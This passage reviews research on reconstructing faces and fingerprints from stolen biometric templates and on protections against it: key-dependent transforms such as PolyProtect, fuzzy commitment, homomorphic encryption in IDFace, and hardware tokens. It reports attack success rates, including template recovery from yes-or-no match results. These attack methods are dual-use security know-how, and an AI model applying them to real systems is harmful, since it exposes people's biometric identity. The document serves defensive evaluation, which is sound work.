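The main test used NIST SD4, which has two rolled prints from each of 2,000 fingers, made by rolling the finger from one side of the nail to the other. The threshold was chosen from 1,999,000 comparisons between different fingers to give a FAR of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate used in most of the face experiments.

Wijewardena and colleagues took templates from four sources: the commercial minutiae extractors VeriFinger and Innovatrics; MSU-LatentAFIS, a minutiae extractor from Michigan State University that they had used to train the minutiae network; and DeepPrint. They then tested the reconstructed prints on three matchers. Each table cell gives the same-image result, then the same-person result.

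| Source of the template | VeriFinger | Innovatrics | DeepPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-LatentAFIS (minutiae) | 99.90% / 98.30% | 99.80% / 97.45% | 99.10% / 92.90% |
| VeriFinger (minutiae) | 100.0% / 96.6% | 99.6% / 90.0% | 35.05% / 26.65% |
| Innovatrics (minutiae) | 99.5% / 94.4% | 99.95% / 88.65% | 24.95% / 18.3% |
| DeepPrint (deep) | 0.55% / 0.75% | 0.35% / 0.05% | 85.95% / 68.10% |

Prints rebuilt from minutiae passed the two commercial matchers between 89% and 100% of the time, even when one company's templates were used to attack the other's product. The abstract gives 100.0% and 98.3% together as the result for minutiae, but the two figures come from different templates. The same-person rate for VeriFinger's own templates was 96.6%.

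Innovatrics' software accepted 1,999 of 2,000 prints (99.95%) rebuilt from its own templates. The company's help page says reconstruction is impossible for the same line of software, so for a customer's practical purposes that claim is wrong.

DeepPrint accepted 1,719 of the 2,000 prints rebuilt from its own templates in the same-image test, and 1,362 in the same-person test. VeriFinger accepted 11 of the 2,000 in the same-image test, and Innovatrics accepted 7. Chance alone would produce 0.2 acceptances, so the rebuilt prints do preserve a little of the finger's real minutiae. That rate could still be useful to a thief with a whole database, but an attack on one chosen person would almost certainly fail.

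DeepPrint rejected most prints rebuilt from the two companies' minutiae, as the last column shows. Wijewardena and colleagues suggest that deep fingerprint systems may therefore be more secure. They attribute the rejections to DeepPrint's sensitivity to blur, gaps and other flaws in the texture of a rebuilt print, which largely do not affect a minutiae matcher.

This argument concerns attacks on DeepPrint that use other systems' templates, so it doesn't show how easily a thief could invert DeepPrint's own. It is also weaker than it looks, because DeepPrint accepted 99.10% of the prints rebuilt from MSU-LatentAFIS minutiae. The reconstruction network was trained on that extractor's minutiae, and the prints it rebuilt from the commercial templates had more broken and missing ridges. The low figures for the commercial templates therefore seem to reflect a mismatch that a thief could reduce by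 training the network on minutiae from the product that made the stolen templates. Training also rewarded prints that a separately trained copy of DeepPrint scored as similar to the original, which probably made DeepPrint more likely to accept them.

### Results on other prints

The 85.95% is one of four results, and the other three range from much lower to higher. NIST SD14 also contains rolled prints, and the team used 2,000 fingers from it. The two FVC2002 collections each cover 100 fingers, with eight plain prints per finger, made by pressing the finger flat. The table gives the rates at a FAR of 0.01%.

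| Collection | Deep template, tried on DeepPrint (same-image / same-person) | Deep template, tried on VeriFinger (same-image) | MSU-LatentAFIS minutiae, tried on DeepPrint (same-image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SD4 | 85.95% / 68.10% | 0.55% | 99.10% |
| NIST SD14 | 96.20% / 82.95% | 0.75% | 99.30% |
| FVC2002 DB1_A | 31.62% / 13.70% | 0.50% | 77.00% |
| FVC2002 DB2_A | 82.63% / 50.89% | 0.13% | 95.63% |

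The rate on DB1_A is about a third of the rate on SD14. Wijewardena and colleagues trained the DeepPrint inverter only on rolled prints, while the minutiae network was also trained on some plain ones, so plain prints should be harder for the DeepPrint inverter. This can explain at most part of the gap, because DB2_A also contains plain prints and its rate is close to that of SD4.

The last column suggests that DeepPrint is part of the problem on DB1_A. Prints rebuilt from minutiae also did worse there, although a different network produced them. The tables don't include acceptance rates for real prints, which would show how well DeepPrint recognises genuine fingers in this collection.

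The thresholds on the FVC2002 collections are also unreliable. With 100 fingers there are only 4,950 comparisons between different fingers, and a FAR of 0.01% allows one false match in 10,000. The threshold therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring pairs, and a single unusual pair could raise it enough to reject many rebuilt prints. On SD4, by contrast, about 200 comparisons between different fingers lie above the threshold.

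None of this affects the contrast between matchers. On all four collections, the commercial matchers accepted fewer than 1% of the prints rebuilt from deep templates.

### Why the fine detail is wrong

The prints rebuilt from DeepPrint templates usually had the right overall pattern, including the shape of loops and whorls and the direction of the ridges. But their minutiae were slightly out of place, missing, or added where the finger had none. A minutiae matcher compares these points, so it found little in common between the rebuilt and original prints.

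Wijewardena and colleagues attribute this to DeepPrint's training. Because people place a finger slightly differently on the sensor each time, the training randomly shifts and rotates the prints, and the network learns to produce the same template regardless. The team inverted the templates of three prints of one finger, taken at different positions and angles. The templates were virtually the same, and the rebuilt prints were identical, including their position in the image.

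The lost position causes trouble during training, though it would not by itself defeat a minutiae matcher, because matchers line up two prints before comparing them. Suppose the ridges repeat every 8 pixels, and the network draws the finger perfectly but 4 pixels too far to the right. Wherever the original has a vertical ridge, the rebuilt print has a valley, and the pixel loss is about as high as it can be. The network therefore cannot learn from this loss where each ridge ends. The minutiae loss has the same weakness because it also compares maps position by position, which may be why it did not help.

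They also suggest a simpler explanation, that DeepPrint may not record minutiae positions as precisely as a minutiae template does. In that case, better training could not recover them.

### Why faces carried over better

In the Idiap tests with StyleGAN, other recognition systems accepted faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates between 36% and 74% of the time. The corresponding figure for fingerprints is below 1%, but the two tests differ. All the face systems were neural networks with similar training goals, so a face that matched in one had a fair chance of matching in another. The fingerprint tests used VeriFinger and Innovatrics, which compare individual points that DeepPrint was not required to reproduce.

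Testing the rebuilt prints on a second deep fingerprint network would be a closer parallel. Wijewardena and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show whether a print rebuilt from a stolen deep template would be accepted by another deep system.

Position also matters less for faces, because face systems usually crop and align each photograph before making a template, so that the eyes always fall in about the same place. The rebuilt face then lines up with the original, and the two can be meaningfully compared pixel by pixel. Training data are also easier to find for faces. Tangari and colleagues used two public fingerprint collections that covered only 336 and 600 people or fingers, and enlarged them with altered copies of the prints. They suspect the small collections are why their reconstruction became impractical when the attacker had prepared his images differently from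 the system.

The harm also differs, because people may recognise someone from a rebuilt face but not from a rebuilt fingerprint. A stolen fingerprint template is dangerous mainly because somebody could use it to get past a matcher or to link a person to prints in another database. Both usually require the right minutiae, because most matchers and human examiners rely on them. A print with the right pattern but the wrong minutiae is of little use for either purpose, so the third premise, that the rebuilt image is an invention, has more force for fingerprints than for faces.

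### A safer template or an unfinished attack

These results may mean that deep fingerprint templates are inherently safer. A template that stays the same wherever the finger lies has permanently lost some information, and 200 bytes leave limited room for exact minutiae. Wijewardena and colleagues gave their attacker DeepPrint's internals and nearly half a million prints, but the attacker still could not get past a commercial matcher.

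The weak results may instead reflect a first attempt. Losing the print's position on the sensor doesn't hinder a thief, who needs only the arrangement of the minutiae relative to each other, and DeepPrint's training gives it no reason to discard that arrangement. Half of the template comes from a branch that learned to find minutiae. Wijewardena and colleagues think that aligning the original prints before training might allow better supervision of the fine detail, but they left this for future work. Inversion of minutiae templates also began badly, at 23% in 2007, but reached 99.70% in 2010.

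The second reading seems more likely to be right, though the experiments do not settle it. The evidence for safety is that one network failed against one extractor, and the network's designers point to a specific training flaw that might explain the failure. Direct evidence that the information is missing would be much stronger, but they offer only their suggestion that the minutiae may be imprecise.

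Under either reading, a company that uses DeepPrint cannot treat its templates as harmless if they leak. A thief with the extractor could rebuild prints that the company's matcher would accept most of the time on three of the four collections. The deep template may still protect the user's accounts at other services that match minutiae. A leaked minutiae template offers no such protection, because prints rebuilt from one company's templates passed the other company's matcher in at least 85% of same-person comparisons on every collection.

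A search for later work found only one other inversion of deep fingerprint templates, a 2023 study by Tangari and colleagues, and none from 2024 to 2026. Its rebuilt images are 64 by 64 pixels, so each ridge-valley pair gets only about two pixels if a few dozen ridges cross the print. The study therefore does not help determine whether exact minutiae can be recovered.

Newer templates may be more sensitive to position than DeepPrint's. *Fixed-length Dense Descriptor for Efficient Fingerprint Matching* (2023) describes a deep template that keeps a grid of values for the whole print and adds information about where each value belongs. The method aligns two grids before comparing them and compares only the areas that the prints have in common, which requires knowing which part of the finger each value describes. Wijewardena and colleagues' explanation for DeepPrint's lost detail would apply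 less well to such a template, and the search found no attempt to invert one.

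## What makes a template hard to reverse

A thief with a stolen deep template and the extractor that made it can usually rebuild a face or fingerprint that the same system accepts. Storing templates as they come from the extractor and trusting that nobody can reverse them is called security by default. An operator who wants templates to stay safe after a leak needs security by design, which means adding a mechanism to prevent reversal, stating which secret it depends on, and testing it against an attacker who knows everything else. This test follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay safe when only its key is secret.

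### Three properties in the international standard

ISO/IEC 24745 is the international standard for protecting biometric data. The current second edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has more explicit requirements on irreversibility and unlinkability than the 2011 edition. According to ISO/IEC, it covers the confidentiality, integrity, and renewability or revocability of biometric data in storage or transfer.

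Irreversibility means that knowledge of a protected template "cannot be used to determine any information about the generative biometric data", which is the scan or features used to create it. A scheme that leaked only age and hairstyle would fail to meet this definition, and Terhörst and colleagues read both directly from ordinary face templates. Ordinary encryption doesn't meet it either if the system decrypts the template before comparing it. An encrypted database can still be unlinkable and easy to renew, because encrypting one template twice with different keys gives unrelated results.

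Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two protected templates came from the same person. If two clinics run every face through the same one-way function, with no key, a patient of both clinics has much the same code in both databases, even if nobody can reverse it. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in PerceptFace, a tool that alters faces in photographs so that recognition software no longer identifies them. When they used an altered picture to search about 107,000 photographs, an unaltered picture of the same person ranked first 3.6% of the time, but another altered picture of that person ranked first 91.7% of the time. They attribute this partly to tools that give each person a consistent substitute identity.

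Renewability means that an operator can make several unlinkable templates from one person's face, each of which can still be used to recognise the person without revealing the original. The standard distinguishes this from revocability, which means the operator can stop a particular template from working. Bhatta and colleagues propose moving a victim to another copy of the network. This provides revocability but probably not renewability, because someone who can translate templates between networks, as Rubab and colleagues did, could link the old template to the new one.

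### Protection without a secret

Some schemes, known as privacy-preserving face recognition, scramble the picture on the user's phone so that the company's server can match the face without receiving a viewable image. PartialFace removes the broad, smooth parts of the picture and shuffles the fine detail. MinusFace subtracts a reconstruction of the face from the original and shuffles the small remainder. DecoyFace replaces the information that a reconstruction network uses with another person's, so the network produces the wrong face. None of the three requires the user to hold a key.

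Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the company running the server and can put any picture through the scrambling program. They trained a copy of an ordinary face extractor to produce the normal template from the scrambled picture. They then used the diffusion model Arc2Face to draw the person's face from that template. The table shows how often the commercial service Face++ matched the result to the original photograph, at a FAR of 1 in 100,000. It also shows results for two versions of the attack used in earlier studies, in which a network tries to restore the original pixels.

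| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network, trained as in the earlier study | 0% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Pixel network, better trained | 99.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| FaceLinkGen | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |

MinusFace and PartialFace looked safe only because the attacking network was badly trained. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security unless the researchers show that the attack was competent. DecoyFace stopped the better pixel network, but the server could not recognise anyone unless DecoyFace's output contained the person's identity, and FaceLinkGen extracted that identity.

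In a same-person test, Amazon's service accepted 92.6% of faces reconstructed from ordinary, unscrambled templates. The rate fell to 89.0% for PartialFace, 78.4% for MinusFace and 41.9% for DecoyFace. Guo and colleagues wrote their own version of DecoyFace because its code was not public, and left out another method, FracFace, because they could not reproduce its published results.

They also tested four photo anonymisation tools, including PerceptFace. In a search that mixed protected and unprotected pictures, the right person ranked first 0.5% to 3.6% of the time before the attack and 48.4% to 89.6% after it. So identity information survived all seven methods. The four anonymisers are harder to defend because friends must still be able to recognise the altered face.

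Guo and colleagues tested only schemes without a secret key, so they did not test key-dependent transforms, key binding or encrypted matching. They recommend secret keys and encryption as defences.

Han and colleagues reached a similar result for schemes that hide the face image but leave the template unchanged. They used a diffusion model to rebuild faces from the templates of MinusFace, PartialFace and two related systems. On average, 67.6% to 84.4% of the rebuilt faces passed four test systems at a false acceptance rate of 1%, about the same as for ordinary extractors.

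### Transforms that depend on a user's key

A key-dependent transform changes each template with numbers that belong to one user. PolyProtect is a well-studied example. It takes five neighbouring numbers of the template and combines them into one:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅,

where v₁ to v₅ are the template's numbers. The user's key consists of the coefficients c, whole numbers between −50 and 50 other than zero, and the exponents e, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The system repeats this along the template with the same key, stores only the results, and applies the same key to each new selfie.

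In a simplified example with two numbers, the template is (0.5, 0.2), the coefficients are 10 and −20, and the exponents are 2 and 1. The stored value is 10 × 0.5² − 20 × 0.2 = −1.5. A new selfie that produces (0.5, 0.21) gives −1.7, which is still close. If the database leaks, the operator can switch to coefficients 30 and −10 and exponents 1 and 2, and the same face then gives 14.6. With the original coefficients and exponents, the pair (0.1, 0.08) also gives −1.5, so the stored value doesn't determine the template.

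In the full scheme, a template of 512 numbers shrinks to 103 if the groups of five don't overlap. A thief who knows the key then has 103 equations for 512 unknowns, with infinitely many solutions. But he needs only a template close enough to the original to match, and a program can search for one.

Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, ran such a search, assuming the attacker knew the algorithm and every user's key. Earlier tests had searched for a template whose protected version was a small distance from the stolen one. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues searched for one whose protected version pointed in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, and this worked better. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered template would match the original in an unprotected system.

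To resist this attack, they chose each key by trial. The program generates a random key, protects the user's template with it, and attacks the result. If the attack succeeds even at a very loose threshold (20% FAR), the program discards the key and tries another. The ranges below cover two extractors, three photograph collections and overlaps of zero to three numbers between neighbouring groups.

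| Keys | Recovered, FAR 0.1% | Recovered, FAR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.5–100% | 10.5–99.6% |
| Chosen by trial | 0–4.4% | 0–0.9% |

With random keys, PolyProtect is renewable but not irreversible. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues made ten templates per person with different keys and found that the templates' linkability was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (not linkable) to 1 (fully linkable). So a victim could get a new template that is hard to link to the old one, but a thief with the old key could still recover the original embedding from the old template.

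Choosing keys by trial makes recognition somewhat less accurate. With the recommended overlap of three, the system wrongly rejected 0.9–8.5% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1%, up from 0.1–1.1%. The highest figure is for drivers filmed inside a car with a near-infrared camera. Finding a good key took an average of 26 to 30 minutes per person, with more than 400 failed attempts. Enrolling 100,000 customers one after another would take about five years, though an operator could spread the work over many machines.

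These accuracy figures probably also depend on impostors not having the victim's key. Different people had different keys, which by itself makes their templates less alike, and on the drivers PolyProtect with random keys sometimes led to fewer errors than no protection. The key should therefore stay secret even if the template is hard to reverse for someone who has it.

The resistance of chosen keys is also specific to the attack that the program used to choose them. The 2026 paper shows that the original evaluation of PolyProtect underestimated the strongest attacker, and a better search could show the same of the 2026 evaluation. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues accept this and define their worst case as the strongest attack found so far.

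Han and colleagues tried to rebuild faces from templates protected with PolyProtect, MLP-Hash and SlerpFace, three transforms that depend on a key. MLP-Hash passes the template through a small network whose random weights come from the key, then rounds the outputs. SlerpFace rotates the template towards random noise. The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that each test system accepted at a FAR of 1%.

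| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| MLP-Hash, one key for everyone | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |

MLP-Hash did worst, but all users shared one key in this test, whereas its design gives each user a different key. A transform with a single fixed key is effectively another step in the extractor, and an attacker can learn to invert it in the same way. The result is therefore stronger evidence against sharing a key than against MLP-Hash.

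PolyProtect, with a separate key for each test person, cut acceptance by most systems to between 5.6% and 15.4%, still well above the 1% expected for strangers. MobileFace accepted far more, and Han and colleagues don't explain why. They mention homomorphic encryption but, like Guo and colleagues, did not test it.

### Binding a key to the face

Key-binding schemes avoid storing a template by hiding a random key in data that only a similar face can unlock. The best-known is fuzzy commitment, which works on binary templates.

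Suppose the random key is 10. The system first repeats each digit three times, giving 111000, so that it can later correct mistakes. The template from the user's face is 101100. The system compares the two lists position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 010100. It stores this list and a hash of the key, then deletes the key and the template.

At login, a new selfie gives 100100, with one digit different from before. Combining it with the stored list in the same way gives 110000. The majority digit is 1 in the first group of three and 0 in the second, so the system recovers the key 10, hashes it and finds a match. A selfie of somebody else would usually give the wrong key. Ordinary hashing can't tolerate small differences, so the system corrects them before it hashes.

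The operator has no key to guard, but a thief may be able to recover the template from the stored data. In the example, the template has six binary digits, so it has 64 possible values. A thief who has the stored list 010100 can narrow these to four, one for each possible key, and check each against the hash on his own computer. Real schemes use much longer keys, but a thief who has the extractor can try photographs of strangers instead of guessing keys. If the system has a FAR of 0.1%, roughly one photograph in a thousand will unlock the data, and he can then use the key to recover the original template.

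This weakness comes from the extractor's error rate, so a longer key can't remove it. Lowering the FAR makes the search longer but also causes more genuine users to be rejected. The 2020 paper on fuzzy commitments and deep learning concluded that these commitments offer insufficient protection to deep templates. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ruled out key binding for distributing humanitarian aid because it has known accuracy problems and would be difficult to build into their system.

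### Matching encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A simple version hides each number by adding a secret one. Suppose the stored template is (3, 4) and the secret numbers are 50 and 70, so the server holds (53, 74). A new selfie gives (2, 1), and the similarity score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The server calculates 2 × 53 + 1 × 74 = 180 and sends the result to a separate key holder, who subtracts 2 × 50 + 1 × 70 = 170 and gets 10. The server computes the score without learning the template. In this version the key holder needs to know the selfie's numbers, but in real schemes it doesn't.

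In *IDFace*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for finding one person among many. A local server stores the encrypted templates and computes encrypted scores. A key server decrypts the scores and finds the highest. It tells the local server whose score that is only if the score exceeds the threshold.

Multiplying encrypted numbers is slow, so IDFace simplifies the templates until additions are enough. It replaces the 341 numbers farthest from 0 in each 512-number template with 1 or −1, matching their signs, and replaces the rest with 0. For example, (0.7, −0.6, 0.1) becomes (1, −1, 0) if the two numbers farthest from 0 are chosen. A template made of such small values needs far less room than one encrypted number has, so IDFace packs several templates into each encrypted number.

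The simplification reduces accuracy only slightly. In the fastest setting, which keeps only 63 numbers of each new scan, accuracy stayed at 99.82% on LFW and fell from 98.00% to 97.23% on AgeDB. On IJB-C, the true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.1% fell from 98.39% to 97.78%. The drop was slightly larger in one search test on IJB-C, from 96.42% to 95.19%.

The decryption key must stay secret, and Kim and colleagues suggest keeping it in tamper-proof hardware. A thief who steals only the encrypted database learns nothing useful unless the encryption is broken, and encrypting the same template twice gives unrelated results. IDFace therefore meets all three requirements of the standard when only the database is stolen. A thief who also gets the key can decrypt the simplified templates, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiments suggest that coarse rounding may not prevent reconstruction.

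IDFace protects only the templates it stores. The new scan reaches the local server unencrypted, so an intruder who stays on that server can collect templates as people log in. Kim and colleagues consider encrypting the new scan excessive when the main aim is to store templates safely. That is reasonable if the threat is a thief who copies the database once, but not if an intruder stays on the server or users don't trust the operator.

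### What yes-or-no answers reveal

Encryption hides the template from whoever holds the database, but the system still has to reveal whether a person matched. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) showed that these results are enough to recover the template without breaking the encryption. The system accepts every template within a certain distance of the stored one. With enough results, an attacker can find the boundary of the accepted region and then its centre, which is the stored template.

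This took about 11,260 attempts per person at a FAR of 0.1%, and the recovered templates were almost exact. When the system released scores instead of yes-or-no answers, about 513 attempts were enough. Rahimi and colleagues then used Vendrow and Vendrow's method to turn the recovered templates into faces, and tested them on 300 people from LFW. The table gives the acceptance rates after an attack that used only yes-or-no answers, at a FAR of 0.1%.

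| System the face had to enter | From ArcFace | From FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, same extractor | 99% | 100% |
| Different photograph, same extractor | 77.3% | 95% |
| Same photograph, different extractor | 69% | 48.6% |
| Different photograph and extractor | 55% | 33.6% |

The last row is the hardest case and the closest to the situation of a thief who tries a reconstructed face at an unrelated service. Even in that case, the reconstructed faces passed hundreds of times as often as strangers' photographs.

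The attacker in these experiments had advantages that many systems would deny him. He could submit made-up templates directly to the matcher, bypassing the camera and extractor, with no limit on attempts. If a service allowed five attempts a day, the attack would take about six years. Rahimi and colleagues also calculated the matcher's answers without running the encryption. This shouldn't affect the conclusion, because an encrypted system has to give nearly the same answers as an ordinary one to be useful.

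They expect other cryptographic schemes that preserve accuracy to have the same weakness. Encrypted matching therefore needs a limit on attempts and some assurance that new templates come from a genuine device.

### Keeping templates in hardware

A secure chip protects a template by isolating it. The standard describes eleven arrangements, which differ in where the system stores and compares templates. In one, a token such as a smart card stores the template, receives the new scan, compares the two, and returns the result, so the template never has to leave the token. Apple's Secure Enclave does something similar in a phone.

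Protection then depends on the chip keeping its contents secret. If the chip decrypts an ordinary template before comparing it, the template is not irreversible under the standard, and someone who extracts it can attack it like any other. The chip also does not establish that the scan came from a living person, which requires liveness detection.

Hardware doesn't reduce accuracy, because the chip can run an ordinary comparison. But every user needs a device, and a police force or airport that wants to find an unknown person among a million can't query a million smart cards. For searches like that, hardware is more useful for guarding the key to an encrypted database, as in IDFace.

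### Taking identity out of general image encoders

Some companies need to compare pictures without recognising the people in them. A bank might look for forged identity documents by finding photographs with the same background. These companies use general image encoders, networks that turn any picture into a list of numbers, but the list may still reveal who is in the picture. *From Measurement to Mitigation*, by researchers at the identity-verification company Persona, proposes a way to remove this identity information.

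The method averages the lists for each person in a labelled collection, which evens out differences in pose and lighting. It then deletes the directions in which people's averages differ. If three people have the averages (0.9, 0.2), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2), only the first number separates them, so the method sets it to zero in every list. For CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, it removes 192 of 512 directions.

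To measure how much identity information was left, the Persona team trained a simple linear matcher on some people and tested it on others. The table shows how often it recognised two CelebA pictures of the same person at a target FAR of 0.01%. The last column shows the altered lists' accuracy at sorting everyday photographs into categories, as a share of the original accuracy, for two sorting methods.

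| Encoder | Recognised before | Recognised after | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.2% | 100.1% / 99.2% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.5% | 97.3% / 93.5% |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 10.2% | 98.3% / 100.7% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.5% | 85.4% / 83.3% |

The trade-off is mild for most encoders. SSCD lost about 15% of its sorting accuracy but only a few percent on detecting copied images, which is its purpose. The privacy gain is also modest. CLIP's 10.2% is about a thousand times the target FAR, which is far above chance. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 comparisons between different people, too few to measure a FAR of 0.01% accurately, so small differences in the table mean little.

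The guarantee covers only linear matchers. A small non-linear network also did badly after the removal, but the researchers say a stronger one might recover more. Four template inversion attacks had almost no success on these encoders even before the removal, but succeeded 67% to 100% of the time on face recognition networks. The method can't protect those networks, because a face template without identity information would be useless for recognising anyone.

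### Whether strong protection is too slow

Until recently, encrypted search was too slow or inaccurate to use, and this is a common objection to strong protection in general. Kim and colleagues compared several methods for finding one person among a million, using the same desktop processor. They estimated the figures for IronMask and the slowest encrypted method from a smaller test.

| Method | Time per search | Storage |
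|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 seconds | 2 GB |
| IronMask (key binding) | 97.9 seconds | 1,024 GB |
| Slowest encrypted method tested | 290,605 seconds | 132 GB |
| HERS (encrypted) | 48.9 seconds | 16.5 GB |
| IDFace, most accurate setting | 0.753 seconds | 6.6 GB |
| IDFace, fastest setting | 0.126 seconds | 4.1 GB |

The slowest method would take more than three days for one search, while IDFace takes about twice as long as an unprotected search. An airport gate could use either IDFace setting. Search time grows in proportion to the number of people in the database, so searching ten million people would take one to eight seconds without more processors.

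Many systems, such as those used by phones and banks, compare a selfie with one stored template instead of searching a database. IronMask's 97.9 seconds for a million people is about a tenth of a millisecond per person. Guo and colleagues cite an encrypted face comparison from 2020 that took 2.83 milliseconds. Speed was already a poor reason to leave templates unprotected in these systems.

Some encrypted systems are slow. In *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026), one encrypted comparison of two iris scans took 295 to 299 seconds, against 0.003 seconds without encryption, and the scores were almost identical. IDFace avoids most of this delay by simplifying the templates and leaving the new scan unencrypted. A company that can't accept those compromises may still find encryption impractical.

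The objection is stronger where nobody can guard a key. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption for their aid project partly because of the computation it requires and partly because they could not guarantee that the decryption key would be stored safely in a volatile area. They chose PolyProtect instead, and accepted that the system would fail to recognise more of the people it was meant to serve.
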